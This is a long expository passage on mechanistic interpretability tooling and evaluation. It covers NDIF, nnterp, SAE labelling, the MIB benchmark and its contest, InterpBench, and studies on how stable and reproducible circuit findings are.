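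The team at Northeastern runs NDIF with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, on machines that belong to a computing centre at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free for researchers and teachers who have an American affiliation or collaborator. Others can install NNsight on their own hardware. Like Galaxy's servers, NDIF costs more to run as use grows. If the service closed, a project built around a 405-billion-parameter model would be hard to move elsewhere.

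### The silent change in transformers 4.54

In July 2025 Hugging Face released version 4.54 of transformers. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that this release changed the form in which layers in Llama and Qwen models returned their activations, causing silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

A layer's activations come in a tensor, which is a grid of numbers. For a batch of 32 sentences, the first dimension of the grid has 32 entries, one per sentence. Before the change, the layer put this tensor inside a tuple, a kind of list, so scripts used `output[0]` to take out the first item. Version 4.54 returned the tensor on its own. The old code still ran, but with a new meaning:

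| Code | Old version (tuple) | New version (tensor) |
|---|---|---|
| `output` | A list containing the activations | The activations |
| `output[0]` | Activations for all 32 sentences | Activations for the first sentence |

Suppose a researcher tests how much a layer matters by setting its output to zero and measuring how far the logit difference falls. It falls by 3.2 in each of 32 sentences. After the update, her script zeroes the layer's output for only the first sentence, so the average fall is 3.2/32, or 0.1, and she concludes that the layer hardly matters.

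She gets no error message. Testing her script on a single sentence wouldn't reveal the problem, because the first sentence would be the whole batch and the answer would be correct. Other scripts would have failed more obviously, depending on what they did next with the activations.

The same problem can now affect GPT-2. NDIF's *nnsight* documentation for version 0.6.2 described GPT-2 layers as returning tuples and used `output[0]` in its first example. NDIF corrected this in the page for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, which drops the `[0]` and describes the output as a plain tensor. Anyone who copied the old example into a project may still be using it.

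Reading the release notes would not have been enough to avoid this. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* lists six breaking changes, none of them about the form of a layer's output. It also mentions removing code that handled optional outputs, which is probably where the change came from. The aim was to make the models' code shorter and easier to read, which is sensible for the many users who never look inside a layer.

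A related change caused a visible error in one of NVIDIA's examples. The example's own layer still returned a tuple, but Hugging Face's code expected a tensor, so the program crashed, which made the bug easier to deal with. In *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, sbhavani (2026) traced the failure to a later version, 4.57, and NVIDIA accepted the fix within three weeks. Dumas doesn't list the experiments that broke silently, so it is unknown whether any wrong results reached a published paper.

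A researcher can protect an existing project by recording the version of transformers it uses and staying on that version, as Galaxy does with containers. But new models usually need a recent version, and new versions now come out more often. Hugging Face announced in *pypi transformers 5.0.0* that it would move from a minor release every five weeks to one every week. By 29 October 2026 the library had reached version 5.22, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

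### nnterp's tests at loading

Dumas wrote nnterp to combine a uniform interface with the original models. It is a thin layer on top of NNsight that gives the parts of every model the same names. For example, `layers_output[5]` returns the output tensor of layer 5 whether the model is GPT-2 or Llama, and whether or not Hugging Face puts that tensor in a tuple.

nnterp also runs a few quick tests each time someone loads a model:

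- Do the layers' outputs have the expected shape?
- Does changing an activation change the model's output?
- Does skipping layers have the effect it should?
- If the user wants attention probabilities, which describe how much each word draws on the others, do they add up to 1?

These tests caught the 4.54 problem on the day of the release. Users whose versions of transformers and NNsight are untested get a warning and can run a longer set of tests themselves. Bioconductor tests its packages centrally every day or so, whereas nnterp checks the exact combination of software on the researcher's own machine.

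nnterp's tests can't show that an experiment is sound. Its *Model Validation & Testing* warns that a model may modify its attention probabilities after nnterp reads them, so a researcher could be studying numbers that the model doesn't use directly. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks and expects them to miss some subtle bugs.

The code is now in the NDIF team's GitHub account, where users can contribute new features or support for more models. By January 2026, only 72 people had starred the project, which is similar to bookmarking it, according to NDIF's *nnterp* (2024). Stars are a crude measure of use, but they suggest that few researchers had these tests at the time. The tests would reach many more people if they were built into NNsight than they would as a separate package.

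*reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score an AI's answers, has a different safeguard. Some of its functions measure how strongly a component is associated with the score, while others change the component and measure the effect. The two kinds return different types of object, so a program can distinguish correlational results from causal ones even if both appear on the same graph. A user can still misdescribe the result in a paper, but is less likely to do so by accident.

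### SAE collections and Neuronpedia

TransformerLens included code for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) until version 2, when its developers removed it and referred users to SAELens. This separate library was started by Joseph Bloom, who is also credited as a TransformerLens author. SAELens can train new SAEs or load existing ones, and developers contribute through GitHub.

Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every layer of a large model is expensive, so many researchers download SAEs that others have trained. In 2024, Google DeepMind released one of the largest collections, Gemma Scope, for its Gemma 2 models. A company that pays for such a collection also chooses the model, the layers and the training method, and outside researchers have little say in those choices.

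Neuronpedia, the closest successor to Microscope, is a public website where people can search for SAE features, see text that activates them, and try their own sentences. Johnny Lin created it, the nonprofit Decode Research runs it with philanthropic money, and its code has been open since 2025. It also displays graphs from circuit-tracer, an open library that came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme the same year. These graphs show how features influence one another as the model produces an output, so a misleading feature label can distort the explanation of a whole circuit.

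### How a feature gets its label

A large collection has millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand. OpenAI researchers published the basic automatic method in 2023, using GPT-4 to label neurons in a version of GPT-2. Other researchers then adapted it for SAEs:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and save the passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Show these passages to a language model and ask for a short label.
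3. Give a language model the label and some new passages, and ask it to predict where the feature will be active.
4. Score the label by comparing the predictions with the feature's real activations.

The score depends heavily on the passages in step 3. Suppose a feature responds to any repeated name, but the passages that activate it most strongly all contain people's names. The language model labels it "a repeated first name". If the test uses ten passages with repeated first names and ten random passages that don't activate the feature, the label can be correct for all 20. If the test also includes ten passages with repeated city names, which do activate the feature, the label fits only 10 of the 20 active passages, and recall falls from 100% to 50%. Scores for variant callers had the same problem when the truth set left out difficult DNA.

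A better test would include passages that activate the feature weakly, and near misses that fit the label but don't activate the feature. Labelling random directions in the model's activations would also show how good a label can look when there is no real feature behind it. Even a label that passes these tests only describes when the feature is active, not whether the model uses it.

People can find a label in a public database and use it in their own work without seeing how it was made. Neuronpedia displays example passages next to the label, so a careful reader can look for exceptions, but someone who downloads thousands of labels for an automated analysis probably won't. The database should therefore supply the score, the labelling model and the date with every label. Undated pathway data caused similar problems in enrichment analysis.

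### Signs of lock-in

GPT-2 small is still the first model many newcomers see. The opening examples for TransformerLens, NNsight and nnterp all load it. It is one of six models that TransformerLens keeps ready for automated tests, and the other five are smaller. TransformerLens recommends tutorials from ARENA, a training programme, and one of them repeats the IOI study. As with Galaxy's tutorials, the choice of practice material probably influences what people study later.

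A small model is a good choice because it runs on a free online notebook and lets a beginner compare her results with earlier work. *NDIF*, an abstract about the remote service, attributes the focus on small models mainly to limited computing. Old tools limited the choice of models further, because a researcher who wanted to study a new one might have had to wait for someone to rewrite it for TransformerLens.

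Repeating earlier work also keeps old models in use. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) tested a claim about how models choose between a fact they have learned and a false statement in the text. It reused GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B from the original study, which allows a direct comparison. Adding Llama 3.1 8B helps show whether the finding holds more generally.

These examples show why researchers keep using GPT-2 small and IOI, but not how common they are. Measuring that would require counting papers by model, task and year. If use of GPT-2 small stayed high after 2024, when larger models became much easier to study, habit would be a more likely explanation than the difficulty of working with larger models.

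The software also creates some lock-in. The high-level functions in TransformerLens were designed for models that end by scoring every word in their vocabulary. Models that score answers produce a single number instead, so *reward-lens* builds directly on Hugging Face's code. Version 3 of TransformerLens still supports the old names for activations, which keeps existing scripts running and gives users time to switch, but Larson warns that version 4 may remove them. The old loading function is also due to be removed in the next major version.

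The evidence on SAEs is mixed. Free collections and a convenient website make them easy to choose, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark found them no better than ordinary neurons on one of its tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was making SAE research a lower priority after disappointing results on practical problems. That December, the company released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection for its Gemma 3 models that included transcoders, which imitate the computation a layer performs instead of rebuilding its activations. Circuit-tracer also uses transcoders. Researchers have begun to move beyond the original kind of SAE, but they still split activations into many sparse features and label them automatically.

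## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and the problem of ground truth

Shared libraries make interpretability experiments easier to run, but researchers still have to decide which methods to trust. As in genomics, developers usually test their own methods, on models and tasks they choose. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which 23 researchers released in 2025, gives everyone the same tasks, data and scoring. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, one of the 23, also works on NNsight. MIB resembles Genome in a Bottle in some ways, but for most of its tasks nobody knows the right answer.

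### Tasks, models and hidden tests

MIB has two tracks. The circuit track tests how well methods find the connections a model needs for a task. The causal variable track tests how well they find where a model represents a particular concept, such as the 1 you carry when adding 18 and 27.

According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), both tracks include IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions from the ARC test. The causal variable track adds RAVEL, a set of questions about the country, continent or language of a city.

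The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). MIB uses a model for a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. This leaves 11 model-task combinations in the circuit track, counting addition and subtraction as one task.

Each circuit task has a public and a private test set. Researchers upload their circuits to a leaderboard for private scoring, and the organisers' software tests them on examples the researchers can't see. The private IOI sentences contain names and objects that never appear in the public ones, so a method can't do well just by memorising names. Most of the private sets have several hundred examples or more, but the multiple-choice set has only 50, so small differences in score on that task may be noise.

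### Two scores from one curve

A circuit method typically gives every connection in the model an importance score. MIB keeps the highest-scoring connections and patches the rest with activations from a second input, which has a different right answer. If $m$ is the average logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. For example, if the logit difference is 3 in the full model, −3 with everything patched and 0.6 with only the circuit left intact, the faithfulness is 3.6/6, or 0.6.

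MIB repeats this for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to 50%, and plots faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a flat line at 1, and lower is better.

The table compares two made-up methods, using fewer sizes than MIB and joining the points with straight lines.

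| Share of model kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.27 | 0.37 |

For method A, the area under the curve is 0.03 + 0.075 + 0.285 + 0.5, or 0.89. Its curve never rises above 1, so the CMD is 1 − 0.89, or 0.11.

With half the model intact, method B's logit difference is 6.6, more than twice the full model's. This can happen if a circuit leaves out components that lower the logit difference. Method B scores better on CPR, and method A scores better on CMD. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding components that make a model perform well and CMD for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes. CMD is therefore closer to the aim of most circuit research.

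Most of the original baselines used attribution patching. Patching every connection separately would take far too many runs, so this method estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes when an activation changes slightly. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the two inputs. Among the baselines that Arad and colleagues list, a version of EAP-IG had or tied for the best CMD on 9 of the 11 combinations. The better version of EAP-IG scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on IOI, depending on the model, while random circuits scored about 0.7. IOI therefore leaves little room for improvement on this measure. There is more room on ARC's harder questions, where the best baseline score was 0.18.

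### Finding a concept

Suppose a model is adding 13 and 25. Nothing carries, so the answer is 38. A researcher thinks she has found where the model stores the carried 1. She runs the model on 18 + 27, copies only that part of its activations into the first run, and checks whether the answer becomes 48. The score in this track is the share of examples in which the output changes as predicted.

The activations at one point in a model form a list of numbers called a hidden vector. A concept might occupy a few of the numbers, a few SAE features calculated from them, or some other combination. MIB's baselines include a mask that learns which numbers to swap, the same kind of mask applied to SAE features, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions in the vector for a chosen concept. These are the results for Llama-3.1, as percentages averaged over the model's layers:

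| What the researcher swaps | Continent | Country | Language | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 |
| Selected ordinary dimensions | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 |
| Directions learned by DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |

SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the vector. Arad and colleagues give 12 comparisons across Gemma and Llama, and the SAE average is lower in every one. In the best single layer, SAE features scored one point higher in three of the 12.

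This is a fair comparison because the mask was trained on examples in both cases. The result counts against the hope that SAEs would divide activations into the model's natural units. But MIB requires a researcher to name the concept in advance, so it doesn't test whether SAEs can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, which is part of their appeal.

### The 2025 contest

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a contest in 2025. Four teams entered ten methods, eight of them in the circuit track.

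Philipp Mondorf's team combined existing methods. Their best entry averaged three kinds of attribution patching with edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to keep. Yaniv Nikankin's team changed how to build a circuit from the usual importance scores. They recalculated the scores on resampled training data and dropped connections whose effect kept switching between helpful and harmful. Nicolò Brunello's team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections.

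These are the scores on IOI in GPT-2 small, with the number of combinations for which each method had results:

| Method | CPR | CMD | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG baseline | 1.85 | 0.03 | 11 of 11 |
| Mondorf's combined method | 2.43 | 0.03 | 3 of 11 |
| Nikankin's edge selection | 1.89 | 0.02 | 9 of 11 |
| Brunello's path scoring | 2.24 | 0.02 | 3 of 11 |

Arad and colleagues found that the combined method did best on CPR and edge selection did best on CMD. The gains were uneven. Path scoring did very well on IOI in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen-2.5 its CMD on IOI was 0.57, not much better than a random circuit's 0.72. Edge selection scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, compared with 0.09 for a simpler baseline.

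The missing results make the methods hard to compare. Mondorf's and Brunello's teams submitted nothing for the two larger models, and no team had results for ARC in Llama. The teams may have run short of memory, time or graphics processors. The contest also did not measure how much computing each method used, so a method that needed 50 times as much for a small gain would look like an improvement.

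Two of the eight organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, also co-wrote the edge-selection entry. Nothing suggests that the entry used private test data, and such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. But hidden tests work best when the people who hold the answers don't enter the contest.

The only team in the causal variable track improved on DAS by adding non-linear steps. On the three city attributes in Llama, its simpler method scored 84, 70 and 72, compared with 75, 58 and 63 for DAS. The method made no real difference to finding the carried 1. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough non-linear method can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have, so the higher scores need further checks before anyone treats them as progress.

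### MIB in 2026

The leaderboard stayed open after the contest. mib-bench's *leaderboard* lists five code contributors, and one of their fixes in summer 2025 was for ARC submissions.

Researchers have also used MIB in their own papers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for instance, added its attribution method to MIB's baseline code and compared the results with MIB's published scores, so it didn't have to rerun all the older methods.

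The competition has also shown that a circuit can get a high CPR score and still be a poor description of how the model normally behaves. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced a method that learns to rank components and reported CPR scores as high as 9.69 on an extended version of the benchmark. A circuit with a score that high strengthens the model's preference far beyond its normal level.

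Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared the Matryoshka method with their own, JuntaLearner, on MIB's public test set. The Matryoshka method had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. On CMD, where lower is better, it averaged about 0.92 over 12 combinations of model and task, and JuntaLearner averaged about 0.24. The Matryoshka method therefore led on CPR but did worse on CMD than the random circuits in the 2025 contest, which scored around 0.7, although that contest scored connections instead of whole components.

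Vaidyanathan and colleagues also object that both scores give circuits with 1–2% of a model's components the same weight as circuits with 50–51%, where nearly every method does well. They propose averaging over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. In one of their examples, CPR and CMD both rank a method that needs larger circuits and then overshoots above one that works from the smallest circuits up, while the new score reverses that ranking.

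They add two tests of what happens when a researcher patches the circuit itself and leaves the rest of the model alone. "Kill" measures how much this damages the circuit's task, and "net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks. If patching an IOI circuit removed 90% of the model's IOI performance and an average of 30% on other tasks, the net score would be 0.6. Without the subtraction, a circuit made of general-purpose components could look specific to IOI even though nearly every task depends on it.

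On these measures JuntaLearner beat most of its rivals, but it only slightly outscored a much older method, patching one attention head at a time. Averaged over 15 combinations, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 on kill with its default settings, and patching scored 0.64. JuntaLearner's main advantage was speed on Llama, where it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task instead of 97.

Other benchmarks cover different parts of the field, such as CE-Bench, which is specifically for SAEs and appears in the *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). Martian, a company offering $1 million in prizes for interpretability research, argues that the field still lacks good shared benchmarks. It warns against comparing interpretability methods only with one another, since the best of several weak methods may still be useless. It calls for tests that compare them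 with simple methods like prompting on practical tasks, such as finding a hidden backdoor in a model.

### When faithfulness picks the worse circuit

Even CMD depends on faithfulness, which may not identify the better of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. It measured faithfulness on one set of prompts by how closely each circuit matched the full model's probabilities. On a separate set, it counted how often each gave the same answer as the full model.

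For circuits from four automatic methods, the two measures disagreed in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In those pairs, a researcher who relied on faithfulness would have picked the circuit that gave the model's answer less often. Choosing at random would have led to that mistake in about half of all pairs.

The error rate depended heavily on what replaced the missing activations. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues made small and large edits to a known circuit that compares years. The worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs when they used activations from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they used zeros. This supports MIB's decision to use activations from real inputs.

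Geng and colleagues blame patching, which gives the circuit's components inputs they would never receive in the intact model. A circuit can therefore score well because it handles those inputs. When the team restored some of the model's normal signals in 100 selected cases, the wrong preference reversed in 96.

However, their own standard has a similar problem. They also patched the rest of the model when they counted matching answers, and two circuits can give the same answers through different computations. The study shows that two reasonable measures often disagree, but it can't establish which circuit is the real mechanism.

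### Building a model with a known circuit

One way around this is to train models whose circuits are known in advance. InterpBench, from 2024, is a set of small transformers made this way. For each one, InterpBench starts with a simple program and assigns each step to particular parts of the network. During training, it swaps activations in those parts between inputs and rewards the network if the output changes as it would in the program. It also trains the network so that swapping activations outside the intended circuit doesn't change the output.

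When the correct circuit is known, anyone can check whether a circuit-finding method has found it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which extends InterpBench, notes that there is no established way to get provably correct circuits for real transformers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what each component of a circuit does, which MIB doesn't attempt. The test covers 84 circuits with 163 labelled components.

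Even a known circuit requires some interpretation. Geng and colleagues found that copying InterpBench's listed connections into their own software could leave out signals the original circuit relied on, so they had to convert the circuits and check that the outputs still matched.

Zach Furman, an interpretability researcher, doubts that benchmarks can do for interpretability what they have done for the rest of machine learning. If a new image classifier is worse than the old one, a public test quickly shows it. Interpretability has no test of whether someone has understood a network, so Furman argues that researchers must look for ways they might be fooling themselves. He points to a study that applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, an old computer chip whose workings are completely known. The results looked plausible but did not explain how the chip works.

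One of InterpBench's developers replied that the chip study was itself a reason to test methods on models with known mechanisms. Researchers would then only need to make those models realistic enough, and they could improve the models over time.

Furman agreed that this was worth doing but saw a dilemma. Developers can't be sure that a normally trained model learned the algorithm they expected, but a model forced to learn a particular algorithm may not resemble a normal one. He thought this meant that researchers couldn't just raise their InterpBench scores and trust that their methods were improving, though he didn't consider the problem unsolvable.

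MIB's own results give some support to Furman's caution. On MIB's InterpBench model, where higher scores are better and random circuits score 0.44, a version of attribution patching that uses average activations scored 0.78 and one version of EAP-IG scored 0.71. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG did much better, with a CMD score of 0.03 against 0.29 for attribution patching (lower is better). The InterpBench score depends on the known circuit, while CMD depends on behaviour. The reversal could mean that InterpBench is unrepresentative or that CMD gives good scores to the wrong circuits, and there is no third test to settle it. None of the 2025 contest entries has an InterpBench score.

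InterpBench is probably most useful for catching bad methods. If a method can't find a simple circuit in a small model, researchers need a good explanation for that failure before they use it on Llama. Success on InterpBench is much weaker evidence that a method will work on normally trained models, because their circuits may be less tidy.

### DNA motifs as a partial answer key

Some neural networks learn from DNA instead of text, and biologists already know some of the patterns these networks should use. Transcription factors are proteins that help control which genes are active. Each tends to attach to a short pattern of DNA letters called a motif.

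In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) tested three DNA models that predict where five transcription factors bind to DNA. They applied five methods that score each letter of a sequence by its importance to the model's prediction but do not identify the circuit that processes it. They then compared the scores with a database of motif positions, covering more than 88,000 sequences.

The methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The rank correlation between the scores of the two most similar methods was only 0.37, and for one pair it was slightly negative. The highest average Jaccard index for two methods' top 20 letters was 0.49, which corresponds to about 13 shared letters out of 20.

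The methods' success at finding the motifs depended on the protein. In one of the models, the typical overlap with the true position was above 0.5 for CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif. Zhou and colleagues had also chosen MAX as an easy case, but its typical overlap was only 0.2 to 0.4. For SP1 and TBP, nearly all the overlaps were close to zero.

SP1 and TBP attach to stretches of DNA that are unusually rich in certain letters, so a model could predict these sites fairly well from the mix of letters alone. If so, an explanation that ignores the motif may accurately describe a model that has learned this shortcut. The motif database correctly describes the biology, but it is only partial ground truth for explanations of the model.

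To test the explanations against the model, Zhou and colleagues masked the letters that each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. For SP1 and TBP, the predictions hardly changed with any method until most of the sequence was masked. That fits a model that relies on the overall mix of letters, but it would also happen if every method had ranked the wrong letters highest.

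Ordinary papers would rarely reveal problems like these. Zhou and colleagues used an AI model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers published between 2010 and 2025, and its output matched a human check of 100 papers 98% of the time. They found that 86% of the papers used only one interpretability method, most presented just one to three successful examples, and fewer than 3% tested an explanation in the laboratory. Zhou and colleagues want every such paper to use at least three methods, compare them with random scores, and report results for the whole test set, including the failures.

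## Repeating and reviewing circuit claims

Lan and colleagues argue for community guidelines by citing two contradictory studies of the same kind of small neural network, one that learns to combine permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of a list. Five items have 120 permutations, and applying any two in sequence has the same effect as applying a single permutation, which the network has to output. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, and mathematicians understand the task completely, so this kind of network should be about as easy to interpret as any.

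### Two explanations of one network

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with a standard piece of mathematics. It is possible to represent each permutation $x$ by a matrix $\rho(x)$, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two permutations' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. They concluded that the network multiplies the matrices for its inputs $x$ and $y$, then gives each candidate answer $z$ the score

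$$\operatorname{tr}\left[\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z)^{-1}\right]$$

where tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest for the right answer, because its inverse matrix exactly cancels the other two.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design and came to a different conclusion. Nearly every neuron sorted permutations into groups, for example by where the first item ends up. By combining its two inputs, a neuron could rule out a certain item being in a certain position in the answer. Together, these signals for the 25 combinations of item and position identify the answer without any matrix multiplication.

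Most of the earlier evidence also fitted this account. Stander and colleagues could not find the rest, including signs of the matrix multiplication itself, except in a simple case where each matrix is a single number. They also changed the neurons to make negative values positive instead of setting them to zero. This reduced the networks' already tiny error, which made sense if the neurons were detecting groups, but the matrix account did not predict it.

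The third paper found a structure that both had missed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, noticed that the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors among themselves. With five items there can be as few as five vectors. A neuron's response to a permutation $g$ then has the form

$$f(g) = a^{\top}\rho(g)\,b$$

where $b$ is one of the five vectors and $a$ is a fixed list of weights. This is a weighted sum of the numbers in a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also takes at most five values across all 120 permutations, one for each place where $b$ can land, which produces the groups that Stander and colleagues had observed.

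Wu and colleagues then tested how much their explanation accounted for by writing a program that uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network and the differences could reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the program can't guarantee that the real network is right.

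Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 newly trained networks. Checking every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, while using the new explanation took 0.75 seconds. The new explanation guaranteed nearly perfect accuracy for about half the networks but gave no guarantee for the others, many of which departed from it in specific ways. Stander's explanation gave no guarantee for any network, though Wu and colleagues accept that their calculation may have been too pessimistic.

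They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew the group-based explanation could not fit, and the results still pointed in the same direction. Passing the interventions was therefore weak evidence that an explanation was right, although failing them could have shown that it was wrong. This is worrying because Stander's team had been careful, testing 128 networks on every possible input and making several specific predictions. It took 20 months, from the first paper to the third, to work out how a network with one hidden layer operates.

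### One task, 15,840 analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often analysts would disagree if they studied the same model with the same software and changed only the settings. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to file documents explaining the general logic of high-risk AI systems. A circuit is of little use for this if a second competent analyst would file an incompatible explanation.

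The experiment used GPT-2 small and IOI, and varied seven choices:

- how the method scores the importance of each connection;
- what replaces the activations outside the circuit;
- which kind of corrupted sentence supplies the replacements;
- which metric evaluates the circuit;
- the threshold for accepting a circuit;
- the wording of the prompts;
- the random seed, which selects the prompts.

Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale registered the plan in advance and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. The full grid had 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on IOI every time, although the software's documentation listed it as available, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 produced a result.

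A fixed program then turned each circuit into one of nine statements about which layers mattered most and how large the circuit was. The most common statement, at 41.1%, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the second most common, at 28.5%, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that give different statements. Suppose three analysts say "early layers" and two say "late layers". They form ten pairs, and in six of them (3 × 2) the analysts disagree, so the flip rate is 60%. In general, if $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses give statement $c$,

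$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

With nine statements, the rate can't go much above 89%, which it would reach if all nine were equally common. The table shows the actual rate and the rate when Mahale compared only analyses that had something in common.

| What the paired analyses share | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Replacement for missing activations | 70.1% |
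| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

The metric mattered more than any other setting, but most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same one. Circuit size had a much larger effect. Size results from the other choices and is not itself a setting, but under a shared standard, everyone could report a circuit of a certain size. This might not help much, because the 27.5% flip rate is an average that includes very large circuits, which all gave the same statement. Among circuits of 200 connections, the flip rate was still 51%.

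Two circuits both succeeded or both failed on a sentence about 60% of the time, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. If the circuits were different descriptions of one mechanism, they should at least have succeeded and failed on the same sentences. The circuits also overlapped little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04.

Mahale also compared them with random circuits, made by picking the same number of connections from the model's 32,491. When the comparison held size fixed, the random circuits had a flip rate of 42.3%, against 27.5% for the real ones. The method therefore finds something that random selection does not. A breakdown by size makes this result less clear-cut:

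| Connections in the circuit | Flip rate, real circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Real circuits were more consistent than random ones at every size up to 200 connections, and less consistent from 500 to 2,000. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and every other component, so it always gets the same statement. This meaningless agreement explains why random circuits looked more consistent overall (73.2% against 67.7%) before Mahale separated the sizes. The test is useful for small circuits, and the real ones passed it at those sizes.

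Mahale tested only one small model on one task, and had registered a repeat on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it. The grid also gives every surviving combination equal weight. Researchers probably mostly use a few popular combinations, as users of Seurat and Scanpy do with defaults, so published papers may disagree less often. More than half of the surviving analyses used the same metric, because the threshold rejected most circuits under the other three. Statements about layers and size are also much cruder than the original IOI explanation, which includes name movers and other specialised heads. Mahale's results don't refute that explanation, but they show that the output of an automatic circuit search depends heavily on settings that a paper might mention only in an appendix.

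### Resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked at a wider range of models and tasks. They applied attribution patching and its variants to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three tasks: IOI, matching verbs to their subjects, and completing a year with a later one. Their main test was the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. 100 times, they built a new dataset by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again.

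The circuits from bootstrap samples had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Circuits from freshly generated prompts agreed better, at 0.790, as did circuits from paraphrased prompts, at 0.799. Oddly, resampling the original prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones did. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third of the originals, so it contains less variety.

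Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues patched every connection in GPT-2 small without approximation and found that a connection's effect varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation often about half the average effect. With attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Better approximations could remove the extra noise, but a circuit would still be an average over prompts on which the model uses the connections to different degrees.

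They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. With a single cutoff, small circuits could fail because of very small differences. For IOI in one of the Llama models, seven settings gave circuits of only 3 to 12 connections. If two circuits have six connections each and differ in one, they share five of seven distinct connections, which gives an index of 0.71, below the cutoff. The index also weights all connections equally, so a circuit with a stable core can score low if its other connections change. Reporting the index takes little effort and is informative even without a cutoff.

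### The dead salmon

A stable result can still be an artefact. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the data in a way that was then common. Some parts of its brain appeared to respond because the neuroscientists had run thousands of statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux's group had applied the lesson to AI in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). In AI, the equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper collects cases in which popular methods "explained" such networks, including SAEs that found features people could label. In its own demonstration, a simple classifier partly distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of an untrained language model. This is possible because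 the two kinds of review use different words, and some of that difference remains in the activations even when the weights are random.

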